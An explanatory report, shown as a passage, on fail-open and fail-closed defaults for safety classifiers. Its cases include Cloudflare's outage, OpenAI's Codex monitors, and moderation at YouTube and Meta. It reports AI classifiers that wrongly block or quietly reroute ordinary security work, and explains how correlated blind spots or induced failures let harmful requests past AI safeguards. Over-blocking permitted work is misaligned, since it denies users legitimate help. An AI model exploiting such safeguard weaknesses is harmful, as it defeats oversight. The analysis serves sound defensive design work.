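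Operators still use routers because safeguards have false alarms. If each safeguard wrongly stops 5% of benign requests, three that always run would stop about 14% of them, or 142,000 in the earlier example of a million requests. If the three ran only on requests flagged by the example classifier, which flags 1% of benign requests, they would stop about 1,400. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because benign requests that the router flags tend to look dangerous. Even so, the router spares over 2,000 benign requests for each extra harmful one it lets through. That is a poor trade where a miss could be catastrophic, so it makes sense to run a few narrow safeguards on every request.

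When the router stops responding and fails open, none of the safeguards behind it protect anyone, even though they still work. One hour of this downtime a week would raise the share of harmful requests that get through from 5.8% to 6.3%.

The operator could instead send every request to the safeguards while the router is down. That would keep the share at 0.8%, but in the example the safeguards would have to check 1,000,000 requests instead of 10,940, about 91 times their usual load. Unless the operator has paid for that much spare capacity, the safeguards would probably time out too, and requests would then be handled according to the safeguards' own defaults.

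### Safeguards that fail together

The 0.8% figure holds only if the safeguards make independent mistakes. Safeguards trained on the same public datasets, or on labels from the same larger model, will tend to miss the same requests.

For example, suppose a tenth of harmful requests use a style of writing that is absent from all the safeguards' training data, and every safeguard misses all of them. If each safeguard still misses 20% overall, it must miss about 11% of the rest. All three then miss about 10.1% of harmful requests, almost 13 times the 0.8% expected if their misses were independent. Testing each safeguard separately would still show a 20% miss rate.

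If the router's misses all fall in that same tenth, the total stays at 10.1%, because the safeguards would have missed those requests anyway. Removing the router as an experiment would then show no improvement, which would suggest that the safeguards need different training data more than that the router is harmless.

Shared inputs cause the same problem. If the system cuts a long document short, every classifier that reads the shortened version lacks the same evidence. Classifiers that read one language model's internal activity also share an input. Shire and Kim's experiment showed that one model update can throw off the thresholds of such classifiers, so several classifiers on one model could all go wrong on the same day.

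In Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, the human tester and the classifier both approved the same 110 commands, about ten more than expected if their errors were independent. The errors of two language models with similar training probably overlap much more.

An operator can check whether safeguards tend to miss the same items by running all of them on one set of harmful items and counting those that every safeguard misses. If three safeguards each miss 20% of 1,000 items, and their misses are independent, about eight items should get past all three. If 100 do, the extra safeguards add far less protection than their individual miss rates suggest.

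### Cloudflare's outage

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. Its Bot Management classifier gives each request a bot score, and website owners write rules that use the score to keep bots out. On November 18, 2025, this classifier caused the company's worst outage since 2019. Cloudflare (2025) described how it happened:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database. Queries could now see the descriptions of a second, underlying set of tables.
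2. One query builds the classifier's "feature file", a list of the traits it uses to recognize bots. The query didn't specify which database to look in, so it now returned duplicates, and the file doubled in size.
3. Cloudflare's systems sent the file to every machine on the network, as they did every few minutes to keep up with new bots.
4. The software on those machines had room for 200 features, well above the 60 or so it normally used. The new file exceeded the limit, and the code didn't handle the error.
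5. On the newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that passes requests along, the program crashed and visitors got error pages. The older version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero.

The older proxy gave every request a score of zero, which meant "bot". The proxy itself let requests through, but website owners' bot-blocking rules treated the zero as a confident classification and turned away large numbers of real visitors. Owners who didn't use the score noticed nothing. If zero had meant "human", the same fault would have let all the bots in. A program that has no score should return a separate value to indicate this, because the rules will treat any number on the scale as a real score.

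The cause was hard to find because the network recovered and failed again every few minutes. Engineers were updating the database in stages, so the query produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the database it ran on. Staff at first suspected a huge attack, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, happened to go down at the same time. Engineers stopped the new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 an older file had restored most traffic.

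The outage also stopped Turnstile, Cloudflare's test of whether a visitor is human, from loading. Cloudflare uses Turnstile on its dashboard's login page, so most customers who weren't already logged in couldn't get in. Customers whose bot rules were blocking real visitors may have been unable to reach the page where they could turn them off. Logins failed again after the fix, from 14:40 to 15:30, because a backlog of attempts and retries overwhelmed the system.

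Cloudflare Access, which companies use to control who can enter their applications, also rejected most new logins until engineers worked around the fault at about 13:05. People already logged in could continue, and nobody whose login failed reached an application. This was sensible because the alternative was to let in people it hadn't verified.

Cloudflare's email filter failed open. When it lost one source of data on senders' reputations, it kept delivering mail but detected spam less accurately. Cloudflare found no critical effect on customers. Failing open was an easier choice here because the filter still had other evidence to use.

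Failing closed can also weaken security if people find ways around the blocked system. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for companies to ask after the Cloudflare outage, such as whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services, and whether emergency changes had become permanent. A company that bypassed Cloudflare to get its website back lost Cloudflare's protection until it reversed the change.

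### Fail stale, then fail open

Cloudflare has since changed its defaults. Under the plan in its *Code Orange* (2026), a system that receives faulty data first fails stale, meaning it keeps using the last configuration known to work. If that isn't possible, it fails open or closed. Engineers decide which in advance, based on whether it is better to serve traffic with reduced functionality or not to serve it at all.

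Cloudflare's bot classifier now fails open. The software rejects a feature file it can't read and keeps the old one. If there is no old file, it lets the traffic through, because Cloudflare considers a few hours of weaker bot detection much better than downtime. A website owner under attack by bots might disagree, but most of Cloudflare's customers would probably make the same choice.

Failing stale, which means continuing to run the last working version, avoids most of the harm of either default when an update goes wrong. A bot detector that is an hour out of date is nearly as good as a current one. But the software has to detect the fault first. A check for unreadable files wouldn't catch a readable file that makes the classifier give every visitor a zero, so an operator also needs to monitor the scores and reject an update that changes them drastically.

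The old version may also lack the protection that the update was meant to add. If the classifier that Anthropic trained against the Amazon researchers' technique had failed and the system had reverted to the previous version, the technique would have worked again, and every request would still have received a valid score. A team that relies on failing stale should therefore keep a list of old versions that are still safe to use.

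An operator also has no earlier verdict to reuse for a request that nobody has made before. Keeping an older version of the classifier doesn't help if the machines that run it are down, so the operator still has to choose between failing open and failing closed.

Before the November outage, Cloudflare released software in stages and reversed it automatically if problems appeared, but it sent configuration changes to the whole network within seconds. Another such change, made while trying to protect customers from a vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites, caused an outage on December 5, 2025. It affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare now releases most internal configuration changes the same way it releases software.

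A staged release limits the damage from a bad update but also delays protection, so it is hardest to justify for urgent security updates like that one. For one of its systems, Cloudflare sends updates to free customers first and moves more slowly with its most critical customers, who therefore wait longest for new protection.

Cloudflare's engineers use the company's own security products to reach their tools, so a failure in those products can lock out the people who need to repair them. The company built backup routes to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in April 2026. An AI company that puts its classifiers in front of its own engineers' coding agents could have the same problem.

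Google Cloud had a similar outage on June 12, 2025. Its Service Control system checks whether requests to Google's services are authorized and within the customer's quota. A policy with blank fields spread to every region within seconds, and reading it crashed the system. Google promised to redesign the system so that it would fail open, letting requests through when a check malfunctioned.

Failing open is easy to defend for a quota, where the worst likely result is that someone overuses a service for a few hours, but it would be much harder to defend for a check on who may read a private file. When one system does both jobs, engineers need to separate them to give each a suitable default.

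### A request that completes without its filter

As of October 2024, a request still completed if Microsoft's Azure filter was down or too slow, which is the opposite of the default in Cloudflare's newer proxy.

Microsoft's documentation shows how easily a developer could overlook a filter that didn't run. When the filter blocks a prompt, the service returns error code 400 and no answer. When the filter doesn't run on the model's answer, the service still returns the answer, with the success code 200 and an ordinary reason for stopping. The only sign of the failure is an error message inside a field about filter results. A developer who tests an application with a forbidden prompt will see that the filter works, but won't see what happens when it doesn't run.

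The rule lets developers choose the default, but those who haven't read that part of the documentation get fail-open behavior. Some protection remains, because the model may refuse the request and Microsoft monitors the service for abuse. Monitoring can detect a pattern of misuse later, but by then the user has already read the answer.

Slow answers are more routine than outages, because a busy system produces some every day. Suppose 0.5% of the example classifier's answers arrive after the time limit. In a million requests, 5,000 go unchecked, and about five of those are harmful. Failing open raises the number of missed harmful requests from 50 to about 55. Failing closed adds nearly 5,000 wrongly blocked requests to the existing 9,990.

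When a classifier times out, as when it crashes, failing open looks better unless a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. But long requests usually take longer to check, and they may be riskier because they have more room to hide something harmful. The operator should measure what share of the requests that time out are harmful before assuming the usual base rate. It can also raise the time limit, which makes a few users wait longer but leaves fewer requests to either default.

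### Bad answers and no answers

Some products have separate settings for a classifier that can't be reached and one that returns an unusable reply. Cisco's DefenseClaw inspects what coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex are about to do. Cisco's *Fail modes* describes one setting for unusable replies, such as text the program can't parse or a reply with no decision, and another for when the inspection service can't be reached or reports an internal error. Cisco recommends different combinations of the two settings for different users.

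| Where the agent runs | Unusable reply | No reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's laptop, automated build system or best-effort production | Allow | Allow |
| Strict production system for one customer | Block | Allow |
| Regulated system for many customers | Block | Block |

Cisco argues that a missing reply often just means the service is restarting, and that disabling a developer's tools over a restart is worse than a brief gap in inspection. An unusable reply more likely means someone has set up the system wrongly, and blocking the action makes that impossible to ignore. By default, both settings still allow the action. DefenseClaw prints a warning each time and also logs unusable replies.

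The distinction also has a statistical basis. An outage affects all requests alike, so the requests that arrive during it are the usual mix. If the classifier answers thousands of requests properly but garbles its answer to one, something about that request may be the cause.

If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, blocking requests that get a garbled reply from the classifier is worthwhile only if harmful requests are about 100 times as likely as benign ones to produce one. The operator can also run the classifier again, which will usually clear a random glitch but not a problem caused by the request itself.

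An adversary may exploit either default, by causing failures that let harmful requests through or that shut legitimate users out.

Cisco's documentation also warns about an older setting in the same product, also called a fail mode, that defaults to "closed" but has no effect on these checks. An administrator who finds it could easily believe that the system fails closed when it fails open. The only reliable test is to switch off the inspection service and see what the agent can still do.

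### Codex users on the wrong model

A classifier misfire at an AI company can be harder to notice than an error page. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with monitors that sent suspicious cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model.

In *Ask HN* (2026), posted on the technology forum Hacker News on February 12, a paying user reported that replies had suddenly become slower and felt different. The user said that detailed logs listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered, and that the switch happened again later, after they had verified their identity with OpenAI. Commenters attributed at least some of the rerouting to a bug that flagged innocent users, which OpenAI had apparently fixed.

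A post in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company as saying that it would add notices to its Codex apps for users whose requests it had rerouted. Until then, users weren't told about the rerouting, just as they weren't told about Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5. Unlike those limits, the rerouting was recorded in a log file that users could check.

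The notices had arrived by the time Vaughan, who writes a blog about Codex, collected reports of false alarms in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*. Vaughan lists login code, network protocols and security tests among the common triggers. Users also reported flags while speeding up a machine-learning model and reorganizing an ordinary user interface. Vaughan points out that a company's records may be wrong if the company assumes the chosen model did all the work. Any test or approval based on the stronger model's abilities would be wrong for the same reason.

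OpenAI's abuse detection misfired in a different way in June. Users complained that their Codex usage limits were running out too fast, which looked like a fault in how OpenAI counted usage. OpenAI then found that its anti-abuse and anti-fraud systems were wrongly restricting certain accounts, and described the impact as limited. Pulsetic's *Codex Usage Limits Depleting Faster Than Expected* (2026), a copy of the incident record, shows that OpenAI took more than six hours to announce this and three days to declare the problem solved.

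As at Cloudflare, the symptoms appeared elsewhere in the system, not in the classifier that caused them. An operator can find the cause faster by logging which classifier changed the handling of each request, so that support staff can check the log when a user complains about speed or limits.

In October, some Codex users received warnings or lost their accounts for "cyber abuse", according to *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (VPNLab.io, 2026). One had been working out how Samsung televisions behave. Two weeks after the first reports on October 12, an OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and promised a fix. By then, some people who study what their devices send to manufacturers were moving to open models that run on their own computers, where OpenAI's classifiers can't monitor the work.

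### How one flag follows an account

OpenAI's account-level checks, which can cover every request a user sends, turn errors about single requests into errors about a person. Under the earlier rerouting, as Vaughan describes it, a flag first sent one request to the weaker model. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute everything from that account until the restriction ended or the user resolved the flags through the trusted access programme.

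OpenAI says the checks for GPT-5.6 can also carry over between Codex and ChatGPT when someone uses the same account for both, so recent activity in one can affect requests in the other. A programmer whose security tests in Codex look suspicious may therefore wait longer for an answer to an unrelated question in ChatGPT.

A suspension on OpenAI's API can last up to seven days unless support staff lift it sooner. During the suspension, requests fail with an error code, so customers can tell which safeguard is responsible.

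Errors can multiply when a flag has lasting effects. Suppose a user sends 100 benign requests a day, and any flag puts the account under extra checks for the next seven days. A new flag restarts the seven days.

| False-alarm rate per request | Requests affected if a flag covers one request | Requests affected if a flag covers the account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
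| 0.01% | 0.01% | 7% |

Even a classifier that raises only one false alarm in 1,000 requests would keep this user under suspicion half the time. OpenAI's rule is less harsh than the model because it requires a high volume of risky-looking requests. If false alarms were independent, this requirement would nearly eliminate the problem. At a rate of 0.1%, a user who sends 100 requests a day would get five false alarms on the same day less than once in ten million days.

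False alarms on one account are not independent of each other, just as three safeguards trained on the same data are not. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, cites users who reported flags for words such as "secrets", "token" and "scan". A developer whose project uses those words often can set off five false alarms that all repeat the same mistake. An operator could reduce this problem by counting repeated flags for the same wording in the same project as one piece of evidence. It would then react more slowly to someone who really is attacking one target repeatedly, so it may want to keep counting each flag separately for the most dangerous actions.

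Some of the users Vaughan cites also said that the flag carried over into unrelated sessions and that logging out didn't clear it. These individual complaints don't show how common the problem is. The same accounts sometimes couldn't complete the verification for trusted access, which was the official way to clear themselves of suspicion. Like Cloudflare's customers at the dashboard login, they needed something that the original fault had also blocked. A company can avoid this by having a person review appeals through a system that ignores the account's flags.

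## What has content moderation shown about each default?

Platforms that fail closed remove a lot of legitimate posts, while those that fail open leave more harmful ones up. The sudden loss of human reviewers in 2020 and Meta's 2025 decision to require more confidence before removing a post both show this at scale. It is harder to tell which default did less harm, because platforms count wrongful removals much better than the harmful posts they miss.

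### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube normally has classifiers flag suspect videos and people decide what to remove. Every quarter, those people clear millions of flagged videos. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the choice the company faced when the pandemic sent reviewers home that March. It could have removed only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would have left more harmful videos up. Instead, it let the classifiers remove videos by themselves, knowing that some would be innocent.

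Tubefilter (2020) reported that YouTube's video removals nearly doubled in one quarter. In the table, the appeal counts for 2020 come from MyJoyOnline, and the reinstatement counts come from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. The figures for the last quarter of 2019 come from Engadget's *YouTube's appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020), and those for a later quarter come from Google's *Transparency Report*.

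| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals (share of removals) | Reinstated (share of appeals) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2019 | 5.9 million | 108,779 (1.8%) | 23,471 (22%) |
| Early 2020 | 6.1 million | 165,941 (2.7%) | about 41,000 (25%) |
| April to June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,439 (2.9%) | about 161,000 (49%) |
| A later quarter | 9.5 million | 482,453 (5.1%) | 72,301 (15%) |

YouTube's classifiers clearly made more mistakes without people checking them, but the size of the increase depends on what you assume about uploaders who didn't appeal. If YouTube reinstated every video it had wrongly removed, then the stricter approach removed about 43 extra rule-breaking videos for each extra video wrongly removed. If uploaders who didn't appeal would have won as often as those who did, it wrongly removed about 3.5 extra videos for each extra rule-breaking one.

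The truth is probably somewhere in between. People who know they broke the rules have little reason to appeal, and many people who did nothing wrong don't bother. YouTube had also stopped issuing strikes (penalties that count towards closing a channel) for most removals without human review, so appealing was less urgent.

Even at the worse ratio, the decision would be justified for videos that do at least 3.5 times as much harm as a wrongful removal. That probably includes most terrorist recruitment videos, but not most spam. The comparison is rough because people also uploaded different things during the lockdown, and some appeals concern videos removed in the previous quarter. By September 2020, YouTube was bringing more reviewers back.

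### Facebook went both ways

Facebook also sent its reviewers home in March 2020, but its enforcement rose in some categories and fell in others. The hate speech and terrorism figures come from *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020), and the rest come from Gizmodo.

| Posts that Facebook acted on | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
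| Hate speech, Instagram | 808,900 | 3.3 million |
| Terrorism, Facebook | 6.3 million | 8.7 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | about 1 million | 479,000 |
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 |

Facebook's classifiers could act on much of the hate speech without human review, and the company had just improved them in several languages, including English, Spanish and Arabic. For self-harm and child exploitation, it relied on people to judge posts and to help improve the software that finds copies of known material. With fewer reviewers, more of those posts stayed up. Facebook in effect failed open on self-harm, which Rosen attributes to the reduced staffing rather than a decision to allow such posts.

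The missing reviewers can't explain the whole decline. Facebook's self-harm actions had already fallen from 5 million to 1.7 million in the previous quarter, and reviewers left only near the end of that quarter. Rosen also wrote that the company still dealt with the most harmful posts first. Some of the other posts may have come from people looking for support, so leaving them up wasn't always harmful.

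Counting removals doesn't show how much harmful content people saw. A better measure is prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks the rules, which platforms estimate by checking a sample of views. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) included Facebook's first prevalence estimate for hate speech, 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views. The estimate covered the quarter after the big change, so there was no earlier figure to compare it with. Between April and June, Facebook couldn't calculate prevalence for violent content and adult nudity, and it couldn't always offer appeals. The data on both kinds of error are therefore poor for the quarter in which they would have been most useful.

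In March 2020, Facebook banned advertisements for medical masks to stop profiteering. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) recounts how the automated systems then blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for medical workers, while scammers' mask advertisements still got through. A different threshold couldn't have fixed both errors. Facebook needed a classifier or human reviewers that could tell the volunteers from the scammers.

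### Meta raises its thresholds

In January 2025, Meta moved towards failing open. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that automated filters would focus on illegal and severe violations, and that Meta would wait for somebody to report lesser ones before acting. The filters would also need much higher confidence before removing anything. Zuckerberg said the trade-off was that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but also remove fewer innocent people's posts and accounts, according to the transcript in *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* (Hendrix, 2025).

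In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of posts a day and estimated that one or two in ten of those removals were mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. It switched off the automated systems that made too many mistakes while it worked on them, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), these changes halved mistakes in the United States within a quarter. Three months later, *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the drop at more than 75%.

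Part of the drop in mistaken removals comes from removing less, as Social Media Today pointed out. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reported that removals had fallen by as much as half. Suppose a platform removes 100 posts, 15 of them by mistake, and then halves its removals and gets 91% of them right. Its mistakes fall by 70%, from 15 to 4.5. But its correct removals also fall, from 85 to about 45, so it leaves up nearly four more rule-breaking posts for each mistake it avoids. This may be acceptable when the posts are insults, but it could do serious harm when they are threats.

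Meta's precision, the share of removals that are correct, seems to have improved a little. The estimate for December 2024 implied a precision of 80% to 90%, though Meta may have calculated it differently from the later figures. Meta's first global figures, in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), were over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026.

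The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook has roughly tripled since the end of 2024, although Meta has given a different reason for almost every change.

| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's main explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| April to June 2025 | Higher, with no figure in the summary | The effort to reduce mistakes |
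| July to September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely a change in how reviewers label samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| April to June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Two of these explanations connect the thresholds to the harm. Meta attributed the mid-2025 rise to its efforts to reduce mistakes, and it lowered prevalence later that year by adjusting its detection, as Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes. Much of the tripling may still have other causes. If reviewers label more of the same material as violent, measured prevalence rises even though users see nothing different. Meta also said in March 2026 that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence, which makes the newest figures harder to compare with older ones.

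Bullying and harassment rose less, from 0.06–0.07% of Facebook views to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter after the change, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. It rose again in the third quarter of 2025, and Meta again attributed the rise largely to labelling. Meta has not listed it as an exception to stable prevalence since then.

### Threats against members of Congress

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, found a much larger increase in abuse of members of Congress on Facebook. It examined nearly eight million comments aimed at 100 members in the six months before and after the change, as The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reported. Violent threats rose from about 1,800 to 7,600 and hateful comments from 6,900 to 30,000, according to Hutchinson's *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (2026).

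Language models classified the comments, and Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that they were about 79% accurate when people checked the results. If about a fifth of the flagged comments were errors in both periods, the rise would still be fourfold. Meta's thresholds may not have caused all of the rise, because the second period included the start of a new presidency and the killing of a Minnesota legislator, and the study did not compare Meta with a platform that had kept its rules.

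Meta disputes the conclusions and says its own reports show no rise in hateful conduct during 2025, according to Particle News' *Meta Moderation Rollback Linked to Surge in Threats Against US Lawmakers*. Both sets of figures could be right. An extra 5,800 threats would barely change an average over every view on Facebook, but they amount to 58 more for each of the 100 politicians. Meta also loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender in January 2025, and comments that the rules now allow don't count towards prevalence.

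In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticized the company for making the change hastily and not saying what human rights checks it had done, if any. The board asked Meta to find out whether less automated detection would do more damage in countries with armed conflicts or other crises. It had just ruled on three posts from the 2024 riots in Britain that called for violence against immigrants and Muslims. Meta had left all three up, and they were already public when it designated the country a high-risk location. A threshold that suits an ordinary week may be much too lax during a riot, when the same words are more likely to lead to an attack.

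Waiting for user reports works only if the platform then makes the right decision about each reported post. If users report 30% of the posts that break a rule and the platform removes half of those, it removes 15% of the rule-breaking posts. Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* says the ADL, an organization that campaigns against antisemitism, tested how Instagram handles reports by flagging hateful and extremist content, and Instagram removed just 7% of it. Some of the rest may not have broken Meta's rules, which probably prohibit less than the ADL considers hateful.

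*Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos of Coaches* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported a case in November that that excuse doesn't cover. Users had reported AI-generated Facebook videos of coaches touching young athletes inappropriately, and Meta replied that the videos didn't violate its standards. It reversed its decision after the journalist followed up. Meta says it concentrates on the most severe harms, but a post in a severe category still stays up if the person or system reviewing the report gets it wrong.

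Meta is now cutting its human reviewers by choice. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June 2026 and that the company planned to replace 90% of its review staff. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports employees' complaints that the AI systems take down posts they shouldn't, especially in languages other than English, and that users find it harder to get mistakes fixed. It also reports Meta's reply that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Meta's figures are averages, so the systems could still be doing worse in smaller languages.

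### Between leaving a post up and removing it

Platforms have options besides leaving a post up or removing it. *Deciding Which Posts to Show or Hide Is a Human Problem* describes milder options that depend on how bad a post is and how confident the platform is about it. A platform can show the post to fewer people, put a warning label on it, suspend the account that posted it, or hold it back until a person has looked at it. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube removes some comments itself and, for the video's creator, filters others that are probably spam.

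Reduced distribution suits posts the classifier is uncertain about because the harm from a post usually grows with its audience. In the earlier example, a miss did 100 units of harm and a false alarm did 10. Suppose that showing a post to fewer people prevents 80% of the harm if the post is harmful, and does 3 units of harm to the author if it is benign. Reducing distribution is then the best action when the post has about a 4% to 26% chance of being harmful. The platform should leave the post alone below that range and remove it above that range.

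The weakness of reducing a post's distribution is that its author may never find out. Platforms usually send a notice and offer an appeal when they remove a post, but someone whose post reaches few people may think it was dull. Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 had the same problem. Reduced distribution also doesn't help much when a single viewer can do the damage, as with a video that explains how to make a weapon.

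*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomized trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. The filter reduced how much offensive content people saw but didn't change how they behaved. It can still help protect readers, but a platform shouldn't expect it to make writers more polite.

Meta also varies its default by audience. It kept proactively hiding bullying and some other harmful content from teenagers after it stopped looking for minor violations elsewhere. For a first violation that isn't severe, it lets users remove the strike by completing a short course on the rules. Users removed over two million strikes this way in the first half of 2025, and nearly half of those who answered a question about it said they hadn't known the rule. A mild penalty does less harm when it is given by mistake, so the platform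 can set a lower threshold for giving it.

### When one flag can end an account

The same approach is harder to apply to child abuse, where a miss is terrible but the penalty for a false alarm is also severe. YouTube normally closes a channel after three strikes, but Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* says a single case of severe abuse, such as predatory behaviour, is enough. Closing a channel removes all of its videos. If a classifier could make that decision alone, one mistake could delete years of someone's work and leave them under suspicion of a serious crime.

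In 2020, YouTube knowingly accepted lower accuracy for child safety and violent extremism. Removals in these areas more than tripled, and they included dares, challenges and other innocently posted videos that might endanger minors. YouTube removed videos based on the classifier's decision alone, but it limited the damage by giving the account a strike only if a person had reviewed the video or YouTube was very confident that it broke the rules. It also put more staff on appeals.

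YouTube failed closed on the video but open on the account. This is sensible for a severe category, because removing the video stops most of the harm it could do, while closing the account adds protection only if the uploader is dangerous. The argument is weaker when the platform has evidence that an adult is contacting children, because leaving the account open then puts more children at risk.

Meta faces this second problem on a large scale. In the last quarter of 2025, its platforms sent more than 2.6 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house, and over 660,000 of them concerned inappropriate interactions with children. Meta's published precision is an average across most kinds of enforcement, so it doesn't show how often accusations of child sexual exploitation are wrong. The Oversight Board has agreed to examine, for the first time, how Meta disables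 accounts.

### What appeals and error rates can measure

Appeals can reveal false alarms but not misses, because nobody appeals against a harmful post that stays up. The number of appeals also depends on how easy they are to make and how much the user has lost. In the later YouTube quarter, users appealed 5.1% of removals, compared with 2.9% in the spring of 2020, and only 15% of those appeals succeeded. YouTube's classifiers may have improved, or more people with weak cases may have appealed. When Meta removed less content in early 2025, it received fewer appeals and restored fewer posts, which would have happened even if its accuracy had stayed the same.

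Precision, as Meta measures it, does not depend on who appeals. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff take a random sample of the posts the company acted on and label each one again. If two people disagree, a third decides. This is possible because reviewers can still look at a removed post, whereas a bank that refuses a card payment never finds out whether it was fraudulent.

A classifier's apparent precision depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Meta says that it wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of the posts people made in the third quarter of 2025. Almost any classifier that flags few posts would have a rate that low, and Meta still made 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, according to The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*. Quarterly averages can also hide short failures. Late in 2025, a bug more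 than doubled Meta's false alarms for what the company called a very brief period.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. An error rate based only on removed posts, like precision, omits violating posts that stayed up, so a platform could report 99% accuracy by removing only the most blatant cases. "Proactive detection" rates also omit violations that nobody caught. Facebook found 95% of the hate speech it acted on in mid-2020 before anyone reported it, but that figure excludes hate speech that both Facebook and its users missed.

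To count misses, someone has to label posts that the platform left up. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) did this for one day of Twitter in September 2022, before Elon Musk bought the company. Native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, with three people judging each tweet. Only 0.29% were hateful. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and violent ones were no more likely to be gone than the rest. Twitter removed scams and adult content far more often, so it could act on at least some kinds of content.

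Stricter automation would not have solved this. No threshold on any classifier gave both high precision and high recall, largely because crude language looks so much like hate speech. The classifiers were much better at ranking, with about half of all hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. At a base rate of 0.29%, removing that whole group would take down about 21 non-hateful tweets for each hateful one, so it makes more sense to send the group to human reviewers.

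Tonneau and colleagues simulated that arrangement, with reviewers starting from the tweets that scored highest and were spreading fastest. As many moderators as Twitter reported having would have prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% of it in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue, well below the maximum fine of 10% under Britain's Online Safety Act. A platform that leaves uncertain posts up can therefore prevent many of the misses by hiring more reviewers, without lowering its threshold for automatic removal.

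## What have payment fraud systems shown about each default?

Payment systems have shown that failing open works well when the possible loss is small, capped and easy to refund. Banks let most small payments through with few checks, ask for proof of identity on many others, and decline the most suspicious. Payment systems have shown much less about the harm of failing closed, because usually nobody finds out whether a declined payment was fraudulent.

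### From a risk score to a decision

Suppose someone uses a card to buy shoes online for €100. The shop's payment company sends the request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card. The bank's classifier estimates the chance of fraud from details such as the amount, device, location and customer's past spending. The bank can then approve the payment, decline it or ask for an extra identity check.

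The identity check is a form of escalation, but the customer verifies the payment instead of a reviewer, for instance by confirming it in a banking app. It needs no review queue, and most legitimate customers get through in under a minute.

In an invented example, a fraud costs €100, and declining a legitimate payment does €20 of harm through the lost sale and the annoyance. The check takes €0.50 worth of the customer's time, stops 90% of frauds and makes 5% of legitimate customers give up. The table shows the expected cost of each action.

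| Chance of fraud | Approve | Extra check | Decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | **€0.10** | €1.51 | €19.98 |
| 5% | €5.00 | **€1.95** | €19.00 |
| 80% | €80.00 | €8.70 | **€4.00** |

The check is the cheapest action when the chance of fraud is between about 1.6% and 64%. The range is wide because a false alarm at this step usually delays an honest customer by only a few seconds. A chatbot operator has no equally quick way to check whether someone asking about viruses is a vaccine researcher.

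### Putting a price on both errors

Fraud teams can apply the rule of choosing the action with the lowest expected harm more literally than most safety teams can, because the harm is mostly money. A missed fraud costs roughly the amount of the payment, which the bank knows before it decides. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) describes the usual trade-off in fraud detection research as one between the likely loss from a missed fraud and the administrative cost of handling a legitimate payment flagged by mistake.

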